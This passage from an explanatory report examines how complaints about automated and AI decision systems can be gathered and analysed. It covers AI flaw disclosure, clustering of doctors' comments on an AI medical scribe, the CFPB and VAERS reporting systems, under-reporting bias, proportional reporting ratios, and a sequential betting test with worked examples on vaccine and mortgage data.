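Outsiders who deliberately test AI models are a different kind of reporter. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a reporting system for them, proposed by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and other institutions. According to Longpre, people who found a flaw at the time either emailed the developer privately and heard no more, or shamed the company on social media. The proposal, which borrows from computer security, includes a standard template that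 helps developers reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would publish known flaws and track the repairs. Appel argues for a shared centre because flaws are often "transferable", meaning that models trained on similar data may have the same ones.

This should work well for a researcher who has got a chatbot to misbehave and can show how. It is less suited to a refused loan applicant, who can't run the bank's model again with a different income and doesn't know whether there is a flaw to disclose. Dai and colleagues also object that a disclosure scheme collects individual reports without necessarily aggregating them or acting on the total. Bug bounty programmes, for instance, usually deal with each bug separately. The two proposals could be combined, though, since a channel that aggregates reports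 could use much of Longpre's template.

### Grouping reports that people write in their own words

A form with fixed categories can count only the faults its designer thought of. Free text lets people report other faults, but then someone has to work out which of several hundred differently worded comments describe the same problem.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, did this with doctors' comments on Abridge, an AI scribe that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. A large US hospital system had offered Abridge to doctors who wanted it. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments in the app.

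Software first converted each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings got similar numbers. A second program grouped comments with similar numbers, and the researchers read each group to identify its topic. Several groups had nothing to do with safety. One consisted of the single word "comprehensive", sent 15 times, and another contained praise for the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome". The researchers removed 77 such comments and regrouped the other 390, which separated the types of error more clearly.

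The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication. The scribe had misspelled drug names, recorded wrong doses, or left out details of how to taper off a drug. Other comments described notes in which the scribe had left out parts of discussions about surgery or attributed statements to the wrong person in the room. The hospital system learned about specific, potentially dangerous errors without having to predict them.

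These numbers can't be read as error rates. Medication made up 18.5% of the safety comments, but this doesn't show how often the scribe gets medication wrong, because a doctor can correct a dose without reporting it. A few doctors also wrote many of the comments, and one submitted 151, nearly a third of the total. The second-largest group, about sleep medicine, seems to have come mainly from one sleep specialist, so it is evidence that the problems occurred but not that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. The sleep group remained even when the researchers kept at most ten comments from each doctor. Counting how many different people report a problem, as well as the number of reports, would at least make such a case visible.

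Automatic grouping is also likely to miss rare faults. In the first round the software left 148 comments ungrouped, and some of them clearly described safety problems. If only one doctor reports a dangerous error, there may be nothing similar to group it with. Somebody should read the ungrouped comments. One person can read 148 in an afternoon, but a million would require a language model. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, summarised groups of comments reasonably well but gave a less organised account when it received the whole unsorted collection.

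### Two American systems

The United States has long run two large reporting systems that handle reports differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders, debt collectors and the credit bureaus that compile people's borrowing histories. It forwards each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if it asks for more time. The company then closes the complaint under a category such as "closed with monetary relief" or, if the customer got only a written answer, "closed with explanation".

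In 2025 the CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints and sent 90% of them to more than 4,000 companies, which answered over 99% on time. According to CFPB figures, companies closed 53% with only an explanation and 37% with some non-monetary remedy, such as a corrected credit record. The CFPB's *Four million complaints* quotes a New Jersey resident who had complained to a company for over a year about a debt they didn't owe, and got it resolved within a week of writing to the CFPB.

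The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to catch the unexpected excesses of illness described earlier, which lead to further research and public warnings. It does little for the person who files a report. Reports include the vaccine, the illness and the patient's demographic details. Between September 1998 and July 1999, VAERS received 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded in on itself after they received RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. If the CDC had only forwarded the reports to the manufacturer and asked it to reply to each family, the pattern could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

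Reports to VAERS are easier to interpret than complaints to the CFPB, because health agencies know roughly how many doses doctors have given and how common most illnesses are without vaccination. The CFPB covers thousands of companies and usually doesn't know how many customers had the same product and received the same decision. A public agency with one benefits system is closer to the vaccine case, since it knows exactly how many claims it has processed.

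#### Have the Bureau's complaints led to enforcement?

Dai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the CFPB's database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. They attribute this to the Bureau's focus on individual complaints rather than to the data, since academics have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together.

The CFPB's *The Bureau’s Enforcement Work* lists complaints among the sources that can lead the Bureau to open an investigation, along with whistleblowers, other regulators and its own inspections. In *Four million complaints*, the CFPB said that complaints show it where to focus enforcement, and linked them to its plan for new credit reporting rules, including a ban on medical debt in credit reports. (It finalised that ban in January 2025, and a federal court struck it down six months later.) Outside scholars give a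 similar account. In *Skeletons in the Database*, Ayres, Lingwall and Steinway (2014) say that one purpose of the complaint process is to help focus enforcement using aggregate complaints, and Littwin (2016) reports that the Bureau uses complaints to inform inspections, rules and enforcement.

So the remark is too strong if it means that complaints play no part in enforcement. But in its general statements, the Bureau doesn't identify a case that began because of a pattern in the database, or a level of complaints that obliges it to investigate. Complaints therefore seem to inform enforcement at the Bureau's discretion, which is weaker than what Dai and colleagues mean by tying reports to action.

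That discretion has become more important. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (2026), a memo by the advocacy groups Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, reports that the Bureau has permanently dismissed 23 enforcement actions that were pending when President Trump returned to office. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to make the complaints team 40% smaller than it was at the start of 2025.

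#### The end of published narratives

For over a decade, consumers could choose to have the CFPB publish their complaints in their own words. On 14 August 2026, it stopped publishing these narratives and its charts of complaint data. It argued that the narratives were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that they needlessly harmed companies' reputations. The CFPB moved the old narratives to an online reading room, and it still collects complaints, forwards them and shares them with other agencies.

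Scott Pluta disputes these reasons in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026). He points out that companies could publish their side next to each narrative, and that no narrative appeared until the company had confirmed that the writer was a real customer. The Bureau is right that the narratives can't show how often a bank mistreats people. But VAERS reports are also unverified and unrepresentative, and they are useful because the agencies treat them as a reason to investigate.

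The loss mainly affects outsiders. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) describes using the complaints repeatedly as a data reporter at ProPublica, because people's own accounts of their frustration often pointed to larger problems. Outsiders can still count complaints about a company by category, but a new kind of fault doesn't have a category yet, so it would show up first in the text of the complaints.

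### How few people report, and who stays silent

The research organisation KFF found that Americans with health plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that people appealed. Those cases were probably stronger than average, and many of the unappealed denials must have been correct. But if even one in twenty of the unappealed denials was wrong, they would outnumber the reversed denials by more than ten to one.

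Fraud victims report more often, though still not very often. Orrick's *CFPB releases annual financial literacy report for 2025* (2026) puts the losses people reported to federal agencies in 2024 at between $12.5 billion and $16.6 billion, and says the true cost could be six or seven times higher. Even with a feedback box inside the app, 415 of the 470 physicians in the scribe study never wrote a comment, and comments came from under 1% of appointments.

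People are much more likely to report severe harms than mild ones. In a 1995 study of vaccine reporting, Rosenthal and Chen estimated that VAERS had received about 68% of the cases of polio caused by the oral vaccine but fewer than 1% of the rashes that followed measles vaccination. An administrator should therefore expect to hear about wrongful fraud accusations much more often than about £30 overcharges, even if the overcharges affect a thousand times as many people.

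It is hard to measure whether some groups report less than others, because a neighbourhood with few reports might simply have fewer problems. In *Equity in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), Zhi Liu and Nikhil Garg addressed this by studying repeat reports of the same incident, using more than 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department about hazards such as fallen trees. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the tree is known to be there, so the time until the next report indicates how readily people report. As a hypothetical example, if the second report typically arrives after two days in one area and ten days in another, people in the first area report about five times as readily. Liu and Garg found that reporting rates for similar incidents differed substantially between neighbourhoods, and that the differences were related to residents' social and economic circumstances.

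An agency can use duplicate reports to estimate how many people stay silent if several people can see the same problem, such as a fallen tree. But only the claimant sees a wrong benefit letter, so this method can't estimate how many claimants don't complain. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) studied reports of flooding in New York and used the fact that neighbouring streets tend to flood together. If residents report water on every street around a block but nobody reports it on the block itself, the block probably flooded too and its residents didn't report it. A similar method might work for automated decisions. If employees of one firm report that the software misread their payslips, and employees of another firm with the same payslip format report nothing, the agency should check a few cases from the second firm.

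Without such a check, geographical differences in complaints are hard to interpret. In 2025 the CFPB received more complaints per head from Georgia than from any other state, and the fewest from Vermont. Companies may treat Georgians worse, Georgians may know more about the CFPB, or more of them may have hired firms that file complaints for them.

A deployer can raise the reporting rate by asking for reports at the right moment, such as in the decision letter, and by keeping the form short. It could also pay for reports that turn out to be correct, but Dai and colleagues treat the design of such rewards as an open problem. Whatever the method, reports will still come from an unrepresentative few. The safest policy is to treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate and never to treat a lack of reports as evidence that the system works.

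### How collection fails

Many organisations receive plenty of complaints and still miss the pattern, in part because staff close complaints one at a time. Hello Digit, an American company, sold an automated savings tool that moved money out of customers' current accounts, and promised never to take more than they could afford. The CFPB found that the tool routinely caused overdrafts. The company received complaints about overdrafts daily and nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests from 2017 onwards, many of which it denied. Each request was evidence that the algorithm had misjudged what a customer could spare, but the company treated it as a decision about a refund. The remedy is to record the complaint and the claimed error separately, so that a reply can close the complaint while the claimed error stays in a running count that someone outside the complaints team reviews every month.

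Reports also get split between local offices or between organisations that use the same product. Within one organisation, using the same form and the same name for each system solves most of this problem. Between organisations, the vendor or a regulator has to pool the reports. Doctors at the hospital system in the scribe study used several vendors' products, and in a separate survey, Dai and colleagues found that comments were very similar whichever product the doctor used. A pool that covers only one vendor's customers may therefore be too small.

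Staff may file a genuine fault under "user error", as some at Fujitsu did when they closed Horizon incidents under misleading codes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another AI scribe, Hyperscribe. Its developers followed good practice by linking each of 107 clinician comments to a record of their investigation. But one possible outcome was "customer education", which carries a similar risk. It was for cases where the software worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else, such as a field that would fill itself in.

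The label "user error" is often correct. But if thirty clinicians leave the same field blank because they expect the software to complete it, thirty patients have incomplete notes, and explaining the design to each clinician won't stop the next one from making the same mistake. Norman's computer company had the same problem with its Return key. An administrator should count user errors by type, as with software errors, and treat a common one as a design fault. It also helps if whoever decides whether the user was at fault doesn't work for the team that built the product.

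Finally, publicity or an organised campaign can increase the number of complaints. In September 2016 the CFPB fined Wells Fargo $100 million because its employees had opened accounts in customers' names without permission. The blogger austinbrian calculated in *CFPB enforcement actions spike consumer complaints, but changes aren't permanent* that, for a while afterwards, people were about twice as likely to complain about the bank each day. Some had presumably just learned that what happened to them was wrong, so their complaints shouldn't be discarded. Recording the date of the harm as well as the date of the report helps explain such an increase. If complaints jump in September but describe events spread over the previous three years, people are reporting old harm after seeing the news, and the bank hasn't suddenly got worse.

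Campaigns are harder to deal with. Complaints to the CFPB doubled in 2025, and 88% of them were about credit reporting. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Bureau blamed social media influencers and credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries off their records. Credit bureaus and other companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud and another 302,000 as duplicates.

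The companies that people complain about decide which complaints to return for suspected fraud, and those complaints don't appear in the public database. One national credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these returns. It may be the only company that screens complaints carefully, or it may be too quick to suspect fraud. An independent reviewer could find out by checking a random sample of a few hundred returned complaints.

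The CFPB changed its complaint process in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). Consumer advocates object that the new process steers people to the credit bureaus before they can complain to the CFPB. In *Trump-Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help*, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center argues that the law creating the CFPB requires no such step. Every extra step will deter some people with real grievances, and will probably deter more of them than of the firms that file complaints for a living.

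A better remedy is to sort the reports after they arrive. Dou and Roh note in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* that the CFPB already confirms that each complainant is a customer and merges duplicates before it publishes a complaint. An administrator can also group reports that share the same template wording and analyse them separately, so that a campaign doesn't outweigh everyone else's reports. The administrator shouldn't delete the grouped reports, because they may be accurate, as they were when Australians campaigned about their debts by posting their stories on #NotMyDebt.

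## Testing whether reports show a pattern

An administrator who can count reports still has to decide when a count is unusual. At the benefits agency in the earlier example, claimants with fortnightly pay make up 5% of the reference population but send 12% of the complaints. That looks suspicious, but in any month some subgroup will send more than its share by chance, and staff who investigate every small difference will soon ignore all of them. A statistical test sets a threshold in advance. A result that crosses it is a *signal*, meaning an unconfirmed statistical or documentary sign of a possible systemic failure.

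Drug regulators usually compare reports about one product with reports about all the others. Dai and colleagues compare the people who report a system with that system's whole reference population, a comparison that detects different faults.

### Comparing one system with others

Regulators receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, often without knowing how many people took each drug. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) addresses this problem using the UK's Yellow Card database of such reports. The *proportional reporting ratio* assumes that if a drug has nothing to do with liver failure, liver failure should make up about the same share of reports about that drug as of reports about other drugs.

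The same arithmetic works for automated decisions. Suppose a regulator holds 2,000 reports about benefits software from several vendors. System A accounts for 200 of them, and 40 of those 200 are complaints that the software misread the claimant's income.

| | Reports naming the income error | Reports naming other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other systems | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 |
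| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The income error appears in 40 of the 200 reports about system A (20%) and 60 of the 1,800 reports about the other systems (3.3%), a ratio of 6.

The usual rule in drug safety is to flag a combination when it has at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what one would expect if the system made no difference. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20. Here, 5% of all reports mention the income error, so one would expect about 10 of system A's 200 reports to mention it, but 40 do. Chi-squared is about 102. These thresholds are still in use. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* applied all three to American drug reports from 2025.

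A study by the European Medicines Agency used an alternative rule that requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio entirely above 1. In the example, the interval is about 4.1 to 8.7. If system A had only 15 reports and three of them named the income error, the ratio would still be 6, but the interval would be about 2 to 17. Both cases pass both rules, but the second depends on three people, so the sensible next step is to read their letters.

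The choice of thresholds matters more than the choice of formula, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). Low thresholds produce more alarms than staff can investigate, most of them false, while high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real side effects. The agency advises anyone who gets too many false alarms to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a high ratio threshold would exclude real harms that are only moderately more common than usual.

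#### What can distort the ratio

The ratio for system A also depends on the reports about other systems in the database. Suppose another vendor's software has the same fault, and 300 of its users report it. The other systems now have 360 reports of the income error out of 2,100, or 17%, and system A's ratio falls from 6 to about 1.2, too low to raise an alarm even though system A is as faulty as before. Drug-safety researchers call this *masking*. It could be a serious problem for AI, because many products use the same few underlying models and may share their faults.

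An unrelated problem with system A can have the same effect. If its website fails for a day and 800 people complain about that, the income error accounts for only 40 of 1,000 reports, and the ratio is again about 1.2. Publicity about the income error pushes the ratio up. If a newspaper story instead prompts 60 more of system A's claimants to report the error, the ratio rises to 11.5 without any change in the software. Duplicate reports can also inflate it.

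Chance also produces many alarms when an administrator checks many combinations of system and error. A regulator that follows 50 systems and 40 kinds of error must examine 2,000 ratios. If none of the systems were unusual, about 2.5% of the ratios would still pass the interval test, which could mean 50 false alarms. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with this problem.

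Even a genuine ratio of 6 doesn't mean that system A makes the income error six times as often as its competitors. The calculation doesn't use the number of decisions each system made. This helps a charity or regulator that can't get that number from deployers, but it means the ratio can miss a system that makes more errors of every kind. A system that makes every kind of error ten times as often as its competitors would attract the same mix of complaints, only more of them, and its ratio would be 1 for every error. The same review article describes an analysis of 100 randomly chosen drug studies, many of which overstated their results, for instance by treating a high ratio as proof that the drug was the cause.

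### Comparing the people who report with everyone else

A public agency with one benefits system has no complaints about competing systems to compare with its own, but it knows who its claimants are. Dai and colleagues designed the test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* for this situation. For each subgroup, the administrator tests whether its share of reports is more than a chosen multiple of its share of cases. If a subgroup makes up 10% of cases and the multiple is 1.5, the test assumes that the subgroup sends no more than 15% of reports until the evidence against this is strong.

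The administrator will want to check for a pattern after every report, since waiting a year for a round number of complaints means another year of harm. But repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate when run once will give a false alarm about 19% of the time if the administrator runs it ten times as the data accumulate and stops at the first positive result. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

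Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The administrator opens an imaginary account with £1 for each subgroup. Before each report arrives, they bet part of each account's money that the report will come from that subgroup. The odds make the bet break even on average if the subgroup sends exactly 15% of reports, and lose money on average if it sends fewer. An account that grows very large is therefore evidence that its subgroup sends more than 15%.

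The test keeps score with the natural logarithm of the money in the account, which starts at 0. After each report, the administrator adds

ln(1 + λ(x − βp)).

Here *x* is 1 if the report came from the subgroup and 0 if it didn't, *p* is the subgroup's share of the reference population, β is the chosen factor, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The administrator must choose λ before seeing the report.

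Suppose the subgroup that makes up 10% of cases actually sends 25% of reports. The best fixed bet is then λ = 0.78. Each report from the subgroup multiplies the money by 1.67 and adds 0.511 to the score. Each report from anyone else multiplies the money by 0.88 and subtracts 0.125. A quarter of reports are of the first kind, so the average gain per report is

0.25 × 0.511 − 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.034.

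If the subgroup sent only 15% of reports, the same bet would, on average, leave the amount of money unchanged (0.15 × 1.67 + 0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 1).

The alarm threshold is the logarithm of the number of subgroups divided by the acceptable error level. With 20 subgroups and a 5% error level, this is ln(20/0.05) = ln(400) = 5.99. At 0.034 per report, the score reaches the threshold after roughly 180 reports, about 45 of them from the subgroup. The actual number varies with the order in which reports arrive, and it will tend to be somewhat higher because nobody knows the best λ in advance. The procedure in the paper adjusts λ after each report, using the results so far.

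#### Why constant checking is safe

A score of 5.99 means that £1 has become £400. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays a game with fair or unfavourable odds, and stops if they reach £400. On average, they can't finish with more than £1, but they would if they reached £400 more than one time in 400. So the chance of *ever* reaching £400 is at most 1 in 400, however long they play and however often they look at the account. This result is called Ville's inequality.

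The administrator has 20 accounts, each with at most a 1 in 400 chance of a false alarm. The chance that any of them ever raises one is therefore at most 20 in 400, or 5%.

Adding more subgroups requires relatively few extra reports. With 200 subgroups instead of 20, the threshold rises from 5.99 to 8.29, and the same subgroup needs about 245 reports instead of 180. An administrator can therefore include subgroups that seem unlikely to matter. Subgroups can also be based on something other than demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest testing for bad batches of a medicine, and an agency could do the same with software versions, local offices or payslip formats.

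The size of the subgroup matters much more. If it made up 1% of cases and sent 2.5% of reports, its over-representation would still be 2.5, but the alarm would take about 2,100 reports. Even more reports are needed when the over-representation is only slightly above the factor. A subgroup with 10% of cases and 16% of reports is just above the 15% threshold, and would need more than 15,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low factor. The administrator can then retest the same reports at higher factors to see how large the over-representation is, without losing the protection against false alarms.

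At the benefits agency, claimants paid fortnightly send 260 of the year's 2,160 complaints. A test at factor 1.5 among 20 subgroups would trigger an alarm for this group after the agency had received about 470 complaints in total, which would take less than three months. Michigan's lawyers took about 18 months to connect their cases. But the alarm helps only if the agency thought to record pay frequency and somebody has a duty to respond.

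In the basic model, the guarantee also depends on each report being a separate draw from the same pool of potential reporters. Real complaints come in bursts, when colleagues talk or an adviser helps a whole workplace write in. With the bet in the example, the first twelve reports would raise an alarm if they all came from one subgroup, and twelve colleagues could send those in one morning. In a later workshop abstract, Dai and colleagues say that drawing reliable conclusions from reports that are not independent is an open challenge. Meanwhile, an administrator can at least merge duplicates and check whether an alarm disappears when each workplace or adviser counts only once.

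### When over-representation means harm

An alarm shows that a subgroup sends more than its share of reports. It may do so because the system harms its members more often or because they report more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues use *relative risk*, the rate of harm in the subgroup divided by the rate in the whole population. They also consider how many reports a group sends for each person harmed, counting mistaken reports as well as correct ones. The definitions then give

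over-representation = relative risk × relative readiness to report,

where relative readiness is the subgroup's number of reports per harmed person divided by the average for the population.

Suppose the administrator assumes that no subgroup reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average. If the test shows that a subgroup is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least 1.75, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning the system harms that subgroup at least 40% more often than average.

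This conclusion depends on the assumption about reporting rates. A subgroup that reports 1.75 times as readily as average would trigger the same alarm even if its members were harmed at only the average rate. At 2.5 times, a relative risk of 0.7 would be enough, meaning that the system harms the subgroup's members less often than other people. This could easily happen if a trade union or a charity helps one group of claimants to complain. Liu and Garg's finding that New York neighbourhoods differ substantially in how readily they report suggests that 1.25 will often be too low.

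Unequal reporting can also prevent an alarm. If the system harms recent immigrants twice as often as average, but they are half as likely to report it, their over-representation is 1. That is the same as for a subgroup with no special problem, so this test won't detect the problem however many reports arrive. Making complaining easier for people who already complain will push the immigrants' over-representation below 1.

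#### Estimating how many people a system harmed

An administrator who knows something about reporting rates can also estimate the share of a subgroup that the system harmed. At the benefits agency, 260 of the 10,000 claimants with fortnightly pay complained, or 2.6%. Suppose the agency knows that 5% of harmed claimants complain and 1% of the others do. The complaint rate would then be 1% if the system harmed nobody in the subgroup and 5% if it harmed everybody. Since 2.6% is 40% of the way from 1% to 5%, the agency would estimate that the system harmed 40% of the subgroup, which is the true share in this example.

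The estimate is very sensitive to those two rates. If 10% of harmed claimants complain, the same 260 complaints imply that the system harmed about 18% of the subgroup. If unharmed claimants with fortnightly pay complain at a rate of 2.6%, perhaps because they are worried by newspaper coverage, the complaints are consistent with no harm.

Dai and colleagues give a general version of this calculation. It uses how often harmed and unharmed members of the subgroup report, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate for the whole population. In their example, unharmed members report at the average rate and harmed members at twice that rate. If the subgroup is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least 1.5, at least half of its members must have been harmed. The minimum is this high, despite the modest over-representation, because the example assumes that harm only doubles the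 reporting rate. If harmed members reported at 51 times the average rate, which is possible when harm is rare and complaining is otherwise unusual, the minimum would fall from 50% to 1%.

More complaints won't show which assumption is right, because greater harm and greater readiness to complain can produce the same complaint records. Someone has to review a random sample of cases from the flagged subgroup and from other people to find how many decisions were wrong in each. An alarm makes this review practical because it identifies which subgroup to sample.

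### Trials on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues tried the test on two datasets in which other researchers had already found unequal harm. One contained real reports about COVID-19 vaccines, and the other contained real mortgage applications with simulated reports.

#### Heart inflammation after vaccination

For the vaccine trial, the researchers took COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) from the US database VAERS. They replayed the reports in the order they had arrived, with a 10% error level and 29 subgroups defined by age and sex. For the reference population, they used federal vaccination figures, which gave the numbers by age and by sex separately. They therefore estimated the share of a subgroup such as boys aged 12 to 17 by multiplying the share for that age group by the share for that sex.

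At factor 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. US regulators didn't allow the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until about then, so the second flag presumably came mostly from boys of 16 and 17. Raising the factor to 3 delayed the flags only slightly, to 80 and 302 reports, because the over-representation was so large. In about 80 of 100 random orderings of the reports, the test flagged a subgroup by the hundredth report.

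The studies confirming that young men were most affected came out later, so the test might have given health agencies an earlier warning. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that a real administrator could have learned this from case studies doctors published in early 2021, but those case studies would then have been the first warning.

Searching without this knowledge would be harder, though perhaps still possible. If the administrator had tested 1,000 symptoms in each of the 29 subgroups, the alarm threshold would have risen from 5.7 to 12.6, so each alarm would have needed a little over twice as many reports of the symptom. That delay would be tolerable for a strong pattern. It would have been harder to sort through the many alarms about subgroups that naturally suffer more from a given symptom.

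Young men develop myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they would tend to be over-represented among the reports even if the vaccine had no effect and people reported every illness that followed it. The test compares the people who reported myocarditis with the people who received the vaccine, not with those who would have developed myocarditis anyway. Vaccine monitoring often uses the background rate of an illness, meaning how often people develop it without the vaccine, sometimes calculated separately for each subgroup. That rate was needed here to show that the vaccine was responsible. Similarly, claimants with complicated circumstances may be over-represented in complaints about a benefits agency because their cases are hard for either a human or a machine to decide.

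#### Mortgage refusals

In 2021, journalists at The Markup analysed American mortgage applications from 2019 and found large racial disparities in approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used the part of this data that covered three of the largest lenders and about 183,000 applicants. The harm they wanted to detect was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They tested 115 subgroups that combined race, sex and age, again with a 10% error level.

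No complaint channel had existed for these applicants, so the researchers simulated one in three ways. In the first, applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report a refusal, at 90%, compared with 10% of those with the worst. In the second, everyone who was refused reported it. The third reversed the first, so that people whom a lender had good reason to refuse were the most likely to complain.

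The table gives the number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, averaged over 100 random orders. The relative risk of the first subgroup flagged is in brackets.

| Factor | Healthiest finances report most | Everyone refused reports | Weakest finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
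| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

On average, the subgroups that the test flagged had suffered wrongful-looking refusals at well above the average rate, even when most reports came from people with weak finances. This is encouraging because the assumption of equal reporting was false in every version. In the version where the weakest applicants complained most, one subgroup sent 2.7 times as many reports per healthy applicant refused as the average. At a factor of 1.6, the formula would then guarantee a relative risk of only 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6. But the flagged subgroups had an average relative risk of 1.71, so the worst case that the formula allows did not typically occur.

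A simpler test, which counted reports from each subgroup and used an approximate threshold, was faster but less accurate. At factor 1.6 in the same version, it raised an alarm after an average of only 271 reports, but the subgroups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, barely different from everyone else's. An administrator who used it would have started investigating sooner but often investigated the wrong people. With a stricter threshold, the same count was slower than the betting test at every factor. At factor 1.8, when the healthiest applicants reported most, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 trials.

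Raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait for an alarm 11 to 26 times as long, while the relative risk of the flagged subgroups rose only modestly. An administrator who sets a high factor to avoid embarrassment could therefore wait years for an alarm that a lower factor would have given within months.

The simulation assumed generous reporting rates, with even the applicants least likely to complain reporting 10% of their refusals. If only 1% of all refused applicants reported, collecting 638 reports would take about 64,000 refusals. The simulated reporting also depended only on finances, and not directly on race, age or sex, so the simulation didn't test what would happen if, for instance, older Black applicants were treated as badly as the data suggest but didn't complain because they distrusted the process. An administrator most needs the test to work in that situation, and the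 formula gives little reason to expect that it would.

### Faults that affect everyone equally

If an update doubles the error rate for every subgroup, each subgroup's share of the reports stays the same. Every over-representation remains near 1, so the test by Dai and colleagues will not raise an alarm however many reports arrive. It would miss both the billing system that overcharges every customer by 1% and a benefits system that wrongly rejects half of the claims from every subgroup.

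The proportional reporting ratio can detect a fault that affects everyone a system assesses, if competing systems don't share the fault. If system A misreads everyone's income and the others don't, income errors will make up a larger share of the reports about A than of the reports about the others. A regulator with complaints about several vendors can make this comparison, but an agency that uses only one system can't.

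The agency can instead compare the system with its own past, but the total number of complaints is a poor measure for this. In the running example, the agency receives 180 complaints a month, most of them unfounded. If the system's errors doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 a year, total complaints would rise only to about 193 a month, which is within normal monthly variation. Complaints about real errors would double from 17 to 33 a month. The agency could notice that increase much more easily if the form recorded the claimed error and few unfounded complaints claimed the same error.

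Changes in reports over time have many innocent causes. The European Medicines Agency lists rapid growth in a product's use, seasonal demand, publicity about unfounded fears and duplicate reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that rising monthly counts combine the effects of media attention, wider deployment and the rate of harm per use. A deployer can remove the effect of wider use by dividing the number of reports by the number of decisions, since it has both. It can reduce the effect of general publicity by tracking what share of the system's reports name a particular error. A news story that prompts complaints of every kind leaves that share roughly unchanged, but a story about the error itself raises it.

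Analysts should also examine recent reports separately from the accumulated total. If a system has received 10,000 reports over five years and 500 of them mention the income error, a month in which 60 out of 200 new reports mention it raises the overall share only from 5.0% to 5.5%, even though the share for that month is 30%. The European Medicines Agency warns that cumulative statistics respond weakly to such changes, and adds that researchers have done little to evaluate methods of tracking reports over time.

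The betting score can be adapted to these comparisons. The administrator bets on whether the next report will name the income error, rather than whether it will come from a subgroup, and uses the share from earlier years or from other systems as the baseline. Drug-safety researchers have already combined sequential testing with comparisons between products. *Detecting Signals of Disproportionate Reporting from Singapore's Spontaneous Adverse Event Reporting System* (2017) applied an older sequential test to Singapore's drug reports. Dai and colleagues caution that their conclusions about harm apply only to comparisons with the reference population, so an administrator who uses another baseline has to work out again how reporting behaviour could produce misleading results.

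None of these comparisons can detect a fault that has been in every vendor's system since launch and affects every subgroup equally. The reports would look normal because there are none from a system, period or subgroup without the fault to compare them with. To find it, the deployer has to check whether some of its decisions were correct.

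## Measuring error rates without waiting for complaints

A deployer has a record of every decision its system made. It can pick some of them, find out the right answer for each, and count how often the system was wrong. This doesn't depend on anyone complaining, and it can catch faults that affect everyone equally, which comparisons between reports miss. Finding out the right answer is usually the hard part.

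### When the right answer is late or missing

Sometimes finding the correct answer only takes effort. For example, when the law fixes how much benefit a person should get, an official can recalculate the amount from the person's payslips.

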